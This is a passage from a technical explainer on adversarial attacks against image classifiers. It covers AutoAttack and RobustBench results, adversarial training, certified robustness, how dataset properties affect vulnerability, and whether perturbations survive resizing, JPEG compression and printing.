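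Croce and Hein assembled AutoAttack in 2020 from attacks that fail for different reasons. Two are versions of APGD. The first uses the cross-entropy loss, which very large scores can make useless, as in defensive distillation. The second avoids this by dividing one difference between scores by another. In its basic form, its loss is

$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. With the made-up scores of 5 for goldfish, 3 for tench and 1 for shark, the loss is −2/4, or −0.5. If a defence multiplied every score by 100, it would still be −0.5. AutoAttack uses a targeted version that tries several wrong labels.

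The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses a decision boundary, as DeepFool does. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and needs no gradient, so it can expose a defence that works only by making gradients useless. Talluri (2026) reports in *AUTO-ART* that when Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models, robust accuracy was lower in all but one case, often by more than 10 points.

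The RobustBench leaderboard tests every listed model with AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 8/255, an ordinary network has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of zero. The 2017 network by Mądry and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 87.14% and a robust accuracy of 44.04%. Four defended networks from 2019 and 2020 have robust accuracies between 0% and 1.35%, so their defences offer almost no protection.

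AutoAttack can also miss weaknesses, so RobustBench accepts results from attacks adapted to a particular defence. One such attack lowered a network's robust accuracy from 71.28% to 64.20%. MeanSparse, which adds a filtering step inside an already robust network, has the highest robust accuracy of any entry under AutoAttack, at 75.28%, with 93.60% clean accuracy. An adapted attack reduces its robust accuracy to 73.10%. The network it is built on, the best from Bartoldson and colleagues, scores slightly higher on both measures, with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. The filtering step may therefore have made the network harder for AutoAttack to test without making it more robust.

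### Convolutional networks and transformers trained alike

In Bai and colleagues' comparison, adversarially trained ResNet-50 matched the transformer, DeiT-S, once it also used GELU units. At 4/255, DeiT-S reached 35.50% under AutoAttack. ResNet-50 reached 26.41% with its standard ReLU units, whose slope jumps at zero, and 35.51% with GELU units, whose output curves smoothly there. The change also raised ResNet-50's clean accuracy slightly, from 66.77% to 67.38%.

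The transformer also needed the right training schedule. When it was trained with heavily altered pictures and an attack from the start, its accuracy against a five-step attack was only about 4%. When Bai and colleagues instead increased the alterations gradually over the first ten rounds, its accuracy rose to about 44%. In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022), changes to training alone raised ViT-B's accuracy under attack on ImageNet from 28.81% to 34.62% at the same budget, and its clean accuracy from 62.34% to 69.10%. These gains are as large as many reported differences between architectures.

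Training also explained a large gap between DeiT-S and ResNet-50 on a different kind of attack, in which textured patches cover up to 10% of the photograph. Without adversarial training, DeiT-S labelled 47.7% of the attacked photographs correctly and ResNet-50 only 19.7%. DeiT-S had trained on pictures with pieces of other pictures pasted in. When Bai and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with the same technique, it labelled 49.1% correctly.

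A transformer's first step cuts the picture into patches. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, found that replacing this step with a few convolutional layers made the model significantly more robust.

The amount of training data can also change which design is harder to fool. Wang, Li and colleagues trained a vision transformer and ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, with the same procedure. When trained on ImageNet alone, ConvNeXt classified 54.2% of images correctly under a 20-step attack, compared with 52.5% for the transformer. With larger versions of both models and 400 million more pictures from the web, the transformer classified 62.2% correctly, compared with 58.5% for ConvNeXt.

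Wu, Song and colleagues found a smaller lead for transformers on CIFAR-10. Their ViT-B/2 reached 71.31% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for a convolutional WideResNet with three times as many parameters and nearly the same training. They had tuned β for the transformer, and with the WideResNet's β, the transformer scored 70.98%. This leaves little support for the claim that transformers are inherently more robust, but they seem to benefit more from very large datasets.

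### Size and data

Enlarging a model helps most when its training data grows too. Wang, Li and colleagues varied both model size and the amount of training data for ImageNet classifiers. The networks in the table grow from ViT-B to ViT-L to ViT-H. Robust accuracy is the share of photographs labelled correctly under a 20-step attack at 4/255.

| Network | Training pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
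|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet, 1.28 million | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet, 1.28 million | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet, 1.28 million | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | About 13 million | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | About 13 million, longer training | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H/14 | About 13 million, longer training | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-H/14 | About 1.3 billion, much longer training | 83.3% | 68.2% |

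Moving from ViT-L to ViT-H added only 0.2 points of robust accuracy with ImageNet alone, but 2.2 points with ten times as many pictures. The last row combines a larger dataset with much longer training, so the table doesn't show how much each contributed.

Their largest network, with about a billion parameters, reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% under AutoAttack. The previous best robust accuracy in their comparison was 59.6%. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) has since reported 71.54% under AutoAttack on ImageNet, apparently the highest figure so far. If both studies used the same perturbation budget, the improvement is only about half a point.

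Small datasets lack a billion extra photographs, so researchers generate pictures instead. Wu, Song and colleagues trained the same transformer for the same number of rounds on different mixtures of real and generated pictures. With only real CIFAR-10 pictures, it reached 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% robust accuracy against a 40-step attack. When 90% of the pictures were generated, clean accuracy rose to 94.4% and robust accuracy to 73.8%. This gain of about 17 points is far bigger than any difference between architectures in their tests. A larger transformer, trained for longer, reached 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% under AutoAttack, higher than the best confirmed figure on RobustBench.

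Pan, Tang and colleagues suggest in *Rethinking RobustBench* that such scores may be inflated, because the generated training pictures may closely resemble the test pictures. A network could then be less robust on new photographs than on the test set.

For a fixed amount of computation, a larger network isn't always more robust. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted formulas to more than 200 training runs and concluded that the previous leading network was too large for the data it had learned from. They trained one with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, using the same computation and more data, and its robust accuracy was about 1 point higher. The formulas also predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. The prediction is based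 only on WideResNets, and a better architecture or training method could need much less computation.

The limit may be partly due to the test. Three members of the research team labelled the 2,629 altered pictures that had fooled their best network, and got only about 64% right. If people labelled all the other pictures correctly, human accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%. The team classed 727 of the pictures as invalid because the original label no longer fitted. Some showed nothing clear, while others showed a recognisable object of the wrong class. These pictures therefore aren't true adversarial examples, and excluding them raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. Only three researchers judged the pictures, which were tiny and came from their own experiment, but they scored 25 points higher on average on the unaltered versions.

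### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust models usually report clean accuracy without saying what an ordinary model would achieve. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) calculated the gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary models for 186 models from RobustBench. The table gives averages, with gaps in percentage points. The last column includes only models for which Bunzel found an ordinary version with exactly the same architecture. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

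| Setting | Robust models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap to the best ordinary model | Gap to the same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 7.7 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

Comparing a robust model with the best ordinary model overstates how much accuracy is lost to adversarial training, because the best ordinary models are often larger or trained on more data. The last column gives a better estimate, but it isn't a controlled comparison. Many of the robust CIFAR models were trained on extra or generated pictures that their ordinary counterparts never had, which could hide part of the loss.

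*A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) comes closer to a controlled test because it compares the same transformers trained on ImageNet with and without adversarial training. Ordinary training gave clean accuracies of 80.4% to 82.7%, and adversarial training lowered them by about 10 points. In Bunzel's list, the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models trail the best ordinary model by an average of 5.9 points in clean accuracy, and the ten most robust ImageNet models trail by 13.1 points.

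Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that some cost is unavoidable. They constructed a dataset with one strong clue, which points to the right class with probability $p$ and which the attacker can't reverse, and many weak clues, each shifted only slightly towards the right class. They proved that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has

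$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

if the attacker can move each weak clue by twice its average shift. In this formula $\delta$ is an error rate, not a perturbation.

In a made-up example, the strong clue is right 95% of the time, and each of 10,000 weak clues has an average shift of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 1. The sum of the weak clues has an average shift of 300 and a standard deviation of 100, so a classifier that uses only this sum is right about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who moves each weak clue by 0.06 reverses the total, and the classifier is then wrong about 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong clue is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. Without an attack, it is about 5 points less accurate than the other classifier, and no training method can avoid most of that loss and still resist the attack.

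The proof is sound, but nobody has shown that photographs have this structure. Ilyas and colleagues' experiment with mislabelled pictures suggests that photographs do contain many weak, useful clues. In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022), Pang and colleagues blamed the usual definition of robustness, which requires the network to give the same output everywhere within the budget. Their best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has 89.01% clean accuracy and 63.35% robust accuracy, so the new definition didn't remove the loss of clean accuracy in practice.

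Experiments also suggest that models can sometimes be made harder to fool with little or no loss of accuracy on unaltered images (clean accuracy). *RobustART* (2021) found that adversarial training with pixel changes of at most half a grey level raised the clean accuracy of transformers but lowered that of convolutional networks. MixedNUTS, which combines an ordinary network with a robust one, has 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% accuracy under attack on RobustBench. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022) found that larger networks lost less accuracy to adversarial training in robots that navigate by camera, and suggested that even larger ones might lose none.

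The ImageNet results partly support that hope. Clean and robust accuracy rose together as Wang, Li and colleagues enlarged their networks and data. Their best network reaches 83.9% clean accuracy, compared with 80.858% for PyTorch's newer ResNet-50, but has about 40 times as many parameters. The best ordinary model in Bunzel's comparison reaches 91.0%. A huge robust model can therefore be both more accurate and more robust than an ordinary ResNet-50, but it is still less accurate than an ordinary model of similar scale.

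### Attacks the model did not train for

Adversarial training protects best against the kind and size of perturbation used in training. Awad and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to resist changes of 2 grey levels, and it labelled only 8.2% of photographs correctly when the changes were 5 grey levels.

Changing the norm can cause a similar drop in accuracy. Wang, Li and colleagues trained their largest network only against L∞ perturbations. Its robust accuracy was 71.0% at an L∞ budget of 4/255, 70.4% at an L2 budget of 2, and 46.7% at an L1 budget of 75. For an image the size of the goldfish photograph, that L1 budget is about 3% of the total change that the L∞ budget allows, but the attacker can concentrate it in a few pixels. The earlier models in their comparison, also trained only against L∞ perturbations, reached at most 56.2% in L2 and 33.8% in L1, so scale also improved robustness to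 attacks not used in training.

Defended models did much worse in a broader test. According to Talluri, the MultiRobustBench benchmark tested 16 of them against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the most effective attack, accuracy was lower than random guessing. A robust accuracy figure on a leaderboard therefore applies only to the norm and budget listed with it.

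### Robustness that can be proved

All the robust accuracies above could fall if someone found a stronger attack. Certified methods instead prove that no perturbation within a certain size can change the label. Randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues established in 2019, does this for L2 perturbations. The system makes many copies of the photograph, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. If that label has probability $p_A$ among noisy copies and the runner-up has probability $p_B$, the label can't change within a radius of

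$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

where σ is the strength of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the network classifies 90% of noisy copies of the goldfish photograph as "goldfish" and 10% as "tench". The radius is then about 0.64. Because the system estimates the probabilities from a sample, the guarantee has a small, known chance of being wrong. The system also needs hundreds or thousands of classifications per photograph, and the network must first learn to recognise very noisy pictures.

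In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet at an L2 radius of 0.5, using an image generator to remove the noise before classification. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over the goldfish photograph, changes each colour value by only a third of a grey level, so the guarantee doesn't cover the L∞ budgets of 4 or 8 grey levels used in most experiments.

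Proofs for those budgets exist, but only for much less accurate networks. RobustBench lists one small CIFAR-10 network with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so the proven figure is at most 0.4 percentage points below the true one, but the network labels only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly. The software that checks such proofs can also be wrong. Talluri reports that a test called SoundnessBench found bugs in three established programs.

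## Which datasets and photographs are easier to attack?

An adversarially trained network for MNIST digits still labels 89.3% of them correctly when an attacker can change each pixel value by up to about 76 grey levels. A network trained the same way on CIFAR-10 is only 45.8% accurate when the limit is 8 grey levels. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) report these figures in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*. They also report that the best networks for the two datasets differ in accuracy by less than 3 points without an attack. CIFAR-10 is clearly harder to defend, but the comparison doesn't show why.

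Comparing attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet doesn't show which property of a dataset makes its images easier to attack, because the datasets differ in several ways at once. CIFAR-10 images have four times as many values as MNIST images, contain mid-tones where the MNIST digits are nearly pure black and white, and show animals and vehicles instead of pen strokes. ImageNet photographs, at the usual size, have 49 times as many values as CIFAR-10 images, and the dataset has 100 times as many classes and about 25 times as many training pictures. To find out which difference matters, researchers have to change one property of a dataset, keep the rest the same and train new networks.

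### The same pictures at four sizes

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues did this for resolution in June 2026. They took three collections of large pictures and shrank every picture to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes, and Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of dishes in 30 classes. ResynthDB has 17,411 AI-generated pictures, and the classifier has to identify which of 10 image generators made each one. At each size, the researchers trained four architectures, including ResNet-50, with no defence, with adversarial training, with JPEG compression before classification, and with denoising before classification. This produced 192 networks, each trained and tested at a single size.

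For each photograph that a network first labelled correctly, they looked for the smallest perturbation that changed the label. They measured its size by the mean squared error,

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(x'_j - x_j)^2,$$

where $n$ is the number of colour values and each value runs from 0 to 1. Their summary figure, MSE₉₀, is the smallest error that is enough to fool the network on 90% of these photographs. Its square root multiplied by 255 gives a typical change in grey levels. The table shows that change for the most robust network at each size. The rows for a chosen label average over all possible targets.

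| Collection and goal | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, any wrong label | 6.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| VegSeed, chosen label | 12.9 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| Food-30, any wrong label | 4.5 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Food-30, chosen label | 8.5 | 5.5 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| ResynthDB, any wrong label | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| ResynthDB, chosen label | 4.0 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

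On the seed photographs, MSE₉₀ fell from 6.67 × 10⁻⁴ at 64 pixels to 4.32 × 10⁻⁵ at 400, a factor of about 15. Some of that drop comes from a change of network, because the most robust one was an EfficientNet at 64 pixels and a ResNet-50 at the larger sizes. Food-30 gives a cleaner comparison because an adversarially trained ResNet-50 was the most robust network at every size. Its MSE₉₀ fell by a factor of 5.6. An undefended ResNet-50 was far easier to fool on the same photographs. The typical change was 0.9 grey levels at 64 pixels and about 0.4 at 256, the size closest to that of the goldfish photograph.

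These figures are averages per colour value, and a larger picture has more values to change. The total L2 length of the perturbation grew with resolution, from 2.9 to 4.6 for the seeds and from 2.0 to 5.2 for the food, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. Larger pictures are therefore easier to attack if the limit applies to the typical change per pixel, which is closer to what a viewer would notice, but harder to attack if the limit is a fixed total L2 length.

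Forcing a particular label takes a larger change to the picture than causing any error, but the gap usually narrows as pictures get larger. For the seeds, a targeted attack needed 3.82 times the squared error of an untargeted one at 64 pixels and 2.25 times at 400. For the hardest label, the ratio fell from 6.25 to 3.15. The food photographs followed the same pattern, with the average ratio falling from 3.56 to 2.63. On ResynthDB, the average ratio fell to 2.27 at 128 pixels, then rose to 3.90 at 400. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attribute the rise to numerical fluctuations in very small perturbations, but which network was most robust also changed twice between those sizes.

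They proved that the relative increase in pixel change needed to get a chosen wrong label, instead of any wrong label, should approach zero as the number of pixels grows. But the proof relies on the same unrealistic assumption about image classes as the concentration-of-measure theorems. They leave open whether the trend comes from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, the data or the networks.

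The experiment can't separate these causes, because shrinking a photograph removes fine detail along with the pixels. A network trained on 400-pixel food photographs can use textures that don't exist at 64 pixels, and those may be the patterns that a faint perturbation changes most easily. This would fit the result for ResynthDB, where the error fell more than 20-fold and the clues to the right generator are probably faint. A larger input to the network can't be the whole explanation, because the CLIP-based network's error on the food photographs fell 6.5-fold without a defence, even though it converts every picture to 224 by 224 pixels before its image encoder processes it.

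In *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning*, Pan and Zufelt (2020) tested smaller pictures by retraining networks on them at half and double their usual size. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing, the smallest images were almost always the hardest to attack when the network had no defence. The enlarged images contained no new detail, so fine detail can't fully explain why larger images were easier to attack. On CIFAR-100, the normal 32 by 32 images were harder to attack than both the 16-pixel and the 64-pixel versions. Pan and Zufelt suggest that a 16-pixel image no longer shows enough to distinguish 100 classes, many of them similar. They drew no conclusion from undefended ImageNet networks, whose accuracy under attack was at most 3.1% at every size.

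### Contrast

Pan and Zufelt also retrained networks on images with half and double the normal contrast. Halving the contrast of the MNIST digits lowered clean accuracy only slightly, from 98.34% to 97.97%. But under attacks that could change each pixel by up to 2/255, the low-contrast network was about 7 to 8 points less accurate than the others, and the gap reached 33 points for a single sign step of 16/255.

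They suggest that higher contrast makes edges easier to recognise. Arithmetic also explains much of the result. Halving the contrast halves the difference between a 3 and an 8 but leaves the limit on pixel changes the same, so a change of 2 grey levels can do as much damage as a change of 4 did before. Doubling the contrast mostly made networks more robust on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but at a limit of 16/255 it sometimes made the CIFAR networks less robust. Extreme contrast destroys information by forcing some pixels to pure black or white.

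Ding and colleagues came closer to explaining why MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ. They kept the CIFAR-10 pictures and labels and pushed each colour value $x$ away from the middle of its range:

$$\hat{x} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\operatorname{sign}(2x-1)\,|2x-1|^{2/p}.$$

At $p = 2$ the image is unchanged. At $p = 16$, a pixel value of 153 becomes about 232, and the picture starts to resemble a poster printed in a few strong colours. Ding and colleagues adversarially trained a new network for each setting and attacked it with a budget of 8/255. From $p = 2$ to $p = 16$, robust accuracy rose from 43.2% to 79.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 85.4% to 80.0%. Blurring the edges of MNIST digits, by contrast, made the networks less robust.

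The number of pixels, the number of classes and the objects in the pictures stayed the same, so the pixel values alone can produce a gap of more than 36 points. This is strong evidence that MNIST appears robust largely because its images are nearly black and white. A test on Fashion-MNIST also supports this. After adversarial training, robust accuracy was 65.3% on the ordinary clothing pictures and 86.6% on versions reduced to black-and-white outlines, even though the outlines were harder to classify without an attack.

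Greater distance between classes explains at most part of why images with stronger colours are harder to attack. Ding and colleagues tested this by rescaling MNIST until the average distance between classes matched that of a blurred version. The share of predictions that survived the attack was 94.6% on the rescaled digits, 98.6% on rescaled two-tone digits, and 91.3% on the blurred ones. Their networks were all adversarially trained, so the size of the effect on an ordinary ResNet-50 is unknown.

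### How many classes, and how similar

In practice, how similar the classes are matters more than how many there are. ResynthDB has 10 classes, a third as many as Food-30, but its networks failed under much smaller perturbations at every resolution. A network with 1,000 ImageNet classes might still be easier to fool than one with 10, because each added class is another possible wrong answer. If the other scores stay the same, adding a class can bring the nearest decision boundary closer to a photograph but can't move it farther away.

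In *Measuring Dataset Granularity*, Cui, Gu and colleagues (2019) held the number of classes fixed. From CUB-200, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, they picked 50 species that look alike, 50 that look different and 50 at random. They adapted a ResNet-50 to each set and attacked it with DeepFool.

| Set of 50 bird species | Perturbation needed, as a share of the photograph's L2 length | Accuracy after five rounds of DeepFool |
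|---|---|---|
| Similar | 0.0095 | 1.07% |
| Random | 0.0159 | 3.74% |
| Different | 0.0216 | 6.94% |

The network had less than half the margin when it had to tell similar species apart. The comparison keeps the architecture, general subject and number of classes the same, so it isolates the effect of similarity better than comparing whole datasets does. But it is slightly circular, because Cui and colleagues judged similarity by the distances between images in a ResNet-50's internal features and then attacked a network of the same design, which was likely to place those species close together.

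Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Example in Remote Sensing Image Recognition*, seem to contradict this. They concluded that simple datasets are more vulnerable after testing three collections of aerial and satellite pictures, all 256 by 256 pixels. Repeated sign steps fooled a ResNet-50 on 86.3% of pictures in the smallest collection, which has about 2,000 pictures in 21 classes. The rates were 14.3% and 16.1% on the other two, which have 45 and 25 classes and many times more pictures. Chen and colleagues argue that a larger and more varied dataset gives the network more features to rely on.

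Their evidence for this is weak. The collections differ in size, number of classes and content, any of which could be responsible. The pattern also disappears with their second network, InceptionV1, where the attacks succeeded on about 1% of pictures or fewer in each collection. (The paper prints 11.11% for one of these tests, but its count of 94 successes among 25,200 pictures gives 0.4%.) Chen and colleagues also counted a success only if the network was more than 70% confident both before and after the attack. A rate of 14% under that rule may mean that the network often had low confidence in its wrong answers, not that the pictures were hard to attack.

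The amount of training data may still matter. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, constructed a problem in which an accurate classifier is easy to learn and a robust one exists, but learning the robust one takes exponentially more data. On real datasets such as CIFAR-10, they found that the amount of training data was the main factor in robust performance. Ding and colleagues also found that robust accuracy rose steadily with more training pictures on CIFAR-10, but levelled off at 27,000 pictures on MNIST. Differences in robustness between datasets of different sizes, such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, may therefore be partly due to the amount of training data.

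### Cats, automobiles and other classes

Some classes within a single dataset are also easier to attack than others. In *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021) compared classes in six datasets, using adversarially trained networks. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy averaged 52.1% but ranged from 25.3% for cats to 71.6% for automobiles. Cats were the weakest class and automobiles the strongest under nearly every combination of attack and training method they tried, which suggests that the difference comes from the pictures themselves. The largest gap between classes was about 6 percentage points on MNIST and up to 80 among a sample of ImageNet classes.

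Cats are also harder to recognise without an attack, so the perturbations don't account for the whole gap. In *Holistic Approach to Measure Sample-level Adversarial Vulnerability*, Nayak, Rawal and colleagues (2022) report that their adversarially trained ResNet-18 labelled 48.3% of cats correctly before the attack and 16.4% after it, compared with 92.5% and 64.8% of automobiles. If the attack corrected no mistakes, it succeeded on 66% of the cats that the network had first recognised and 30% of the automobiles. Cats were still more vulnerable by this measure, but the gap was 36 percentage points, compared with 48 points for accuracy under attack.

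The wrong label is also often a class similar to the correct one. Tian and colleagues found that attacked images of cats were mostly misclassified as dogs, and dogs as cats, while on a similar dataset, dogs were almost never misclassified as trucks. House numbers with similar shapes, such as 6 and 8, were also mistaken for each other. If this holds for ImageNet, an untargeted attack on the goldfish photograph is more likely to get it labeled as another fish than as a school bus.

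### Two photographs of the same thing

Photographs also differ in how close they are to a decision boundary. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, calculated this distance for a small network that distinguishes ships from aeroplanes in CIFAR-10. One image was at an L2 distance of 0.178 from the boundary and another at 2.14, twelve times as far. Attacks are commonly limited to an L2 distance of 0.5, which is nearly three times what the first image requires but too small for any attack on the second to succeed. Their network worked on a compressed description of each picture, so these distances don't apply to ResNet-50.

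An attacker can't reliably calculate the distance from an image to the nearest point where its label changes from the gradient alone. When Yousefzadeh and O'Leary estimated this distance by treating the network as linear, the result was sometimes too short by a factor of 20 or more. Moving in the direction of the gradient until the label changed worked much better. The point where it changed was on average only 6% further away than the nearest one they could find, although for 7% of the images this path left the permitted range of pixel values first.

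Nayak and colleagues argue that you can't judge how vulnerable a photograph is even from its correct distance to the model's decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, images at about the same distance from a ResNet-18's boundary needed very different numbers of attack steps, and the correlation between distance and steps was low. They attribute this to the attack's path, which is rarely straight and may wind much more for one image than for another.

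This depends on how effort is measured. The number of steps affects computing time, and it can matter to an attacker who may take only ten. But if the attacker has a fixed L2 budget and enough time, the distance to the boundary determines whether the attack can succeed. Nayak and colleagues also tested how much predictions depend on fine detail by splitting pictures into 32 bands, from coarse to fine. Their adversarially trained network typically gave a cat the same label when only bands 9 to 32 were left, but for an automobile it also needed nearly all the coarser bands. Attacks often alter the fine bands, which may help explain why cats are easier to attack.

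Vulnerability also varies within a single photograph. In *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space* (2021), Wang, Chen and colleagues tested one-pixel attacks on networks including ResNet-50 and found the main object far more vulnerable than the background.

### The odds for the goldfish photograph

*Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2021), the largest study of individual photographs, used networks and pictures much like those in the running case. It started with the 19,025 ImageNet validation photographs that all seven of its networks, including ResNet-50 and two vision transformers, labelled correctly. The researchers used three attacks to calculate perturbations on each network and tested them on the other six, which gives 42 pairings of source and target network for each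 photograph. Changes within their limit of 38 grey levels can be large enough to see.

Averaged over the attacks, many photographs transferred in 10 to 20 of the 42 combinations, but 585 transferred in fewer than 5 and 1,743 in more than 25. About half of all the photographs didn't need a calculated perturbation, because random noise or a change of contrast within the same limit made at least one network misclassify them.

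Ozbulak and colleagues warn that the choice of test photographs can distort results. When they drew 10,000 random samples of 1,000 photographs, the highest and lowest transfer rates differed by up to 12.5 percentage points. However, chance alone would produce a gap of about 12 points between the extremes of so many samples if the transfer rate were near 50%, and two ordinary samples would typically differ by about 2 points. The average over 1,000 photographs is therefore reasonably reliable, though it is a poor guide to any single photograph.

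The network's own probabilities roughly indicate how easy a single photograph is to attack. Ozbulak and colleagues divided the second-highest probability by the highest. This ratio is about 0.14 in the earlier made-up example, with 0.87 for goldfish and 0.12 for tench, and close to 1 when two classes are nearly tied. Higher ratios were associated with more successful transfers (a correlation of 0.58 for projected gradient descent) and smaller perturbations (−0.64 for L2 size). These correlations leave more than half of the variation unexplained. One likely reason is that the ratio doesn't measure how quickly the gap between the two scores closes when the pixels change.

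How much the individual photograph matters depends on the attack. In the transfer benchmark, ten sign steps fooled ResNet-50 on nearly every photograph, so they would almost certainly work on the goldfish. The same perturbations fooled VGG-16 on 36.5% of photographs. VGG-16 classifies a given perturbed photograph the same way every time, so that rate isn't the chance that the attack will work on the goldfish. The best estimate before testing would come from photographs with the same class and a similar probability ratio, but published averages rarely break results down that far.

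An attacker can also choose the photograph. Someone with twenty pictures of the same fish could attack each one on several downloaded models and submit the picture that most of the models misclassify after the smallest change. This would probably succeed more often than the published average, which comes from photographs that nobody selected for being easy to attack.

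## Does the perturbation survive upload, and can the system remove or detect it?

In most of the experiments so far, the altered photograph went straight into the classifier. In practice, someone first saves it as a file and uploads it to a service, which may shrink, crop or compress it. Each of these steps changes pixel values, sometimes by more than the perturbation did.

### Saving, resizing and compression

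Saving the photograph rounds every colour value to a whole grey level, which can undo very small perturbations such as DeepFool's. If a red value in the goldfish photograph is 200, a perturbation of 0.3 disappears because 200.3 rounds to 200, while one of 0.7 grows to 1 because 200.7 rounds to 201. Rounding moves each value by at most half a level, and the effects on the score mostly cancel out, so it hardly affects a perturbation with a budget of 8 grey levels.

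Resizing damages the perturbation more because it averages neighbouring pixels. When a service halves a picture's width and height, changes of +8, −8, −8 and +8 to four neighbouring values average to zero, while four changes of +8 still average +8. AI editing tools shrink a 12-megapixel photograph by a factor of 1.7 to 7.1 in each direction, according to *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize* (2026). At 7.1, each new pixel replaces about 50 old ones.

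The goldfish photograph avoids this because it is already 224 pixels square. But a service that ran the full standard preparation on every upload would enlarge it to 256 pixels and keep the middle 224, which would cut off the edges and blend nearly every remaining value with its neighbours.

JPEG compression mainly removes fine patterns. The encoder divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes the brightness in each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from an even tone to the finest ripples. It treats colour in the same way, often at a lower resolution. Each pattern has a coefficient $c$ for its strength, which the encoder rounds to a multiple of a step size $q$:

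$$\hat{c} = q \cdot \operatorname{round}(c/q).$$

In a hypothetical example with a step of 20, a coefficient of 44 rounds to 40. If the perturbation raises the coefficient to 49, it still rounds to 40, and the change disappears. If the perturbation raises it to 52, it rounds to 60, so a change of 8 becomes a change of 20.

The step sizes are usually larger for fine patterns, which people notice less. At quality 75, the common table for brightness has steps from 5 for some coarse patterns to about 60 for some fine ones. A perturbation that randomly raises or lowers each pixel's brightness by 8 levels typically changes each coefficient by about 8. Most fine coefficients in a photograph are close to zero, so with a step of 60 they still round to zero after a change of about 8. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) notes that standard attacks put most of their perturbation into these fine patterns.

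Rounding of coefficients explains only part of JPEG's effect. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested compressing images before passing them to Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about pictures and can choose products on web pages. The share of coefficients they predicted would round back to their original values correlated only weakly with the model's accuracy under attack (0.19 on photographs and 0.26 on web pages).

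### Photographing a printout

A perturbation can survive printing and rephotographing, which distort an image much more than compression does. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, printed altered ImageNet photographs on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone under ordinary indoor lighting, and ran the new photographs through Inception v3. They used 102 randomly chosen photographs for each combination of method and budget. The table shows how many of the pictures that fooled the network before printing still fooled it afterwards.

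| Method | 2 grey levels | 4 grey levels | 8 grey levels | 16 grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sign step | 38.9% | 53.3% | 66.7% | 87.5% |
| Repeated sign steps | 28.3% | 47.6% | 47.9% | 59.6% |
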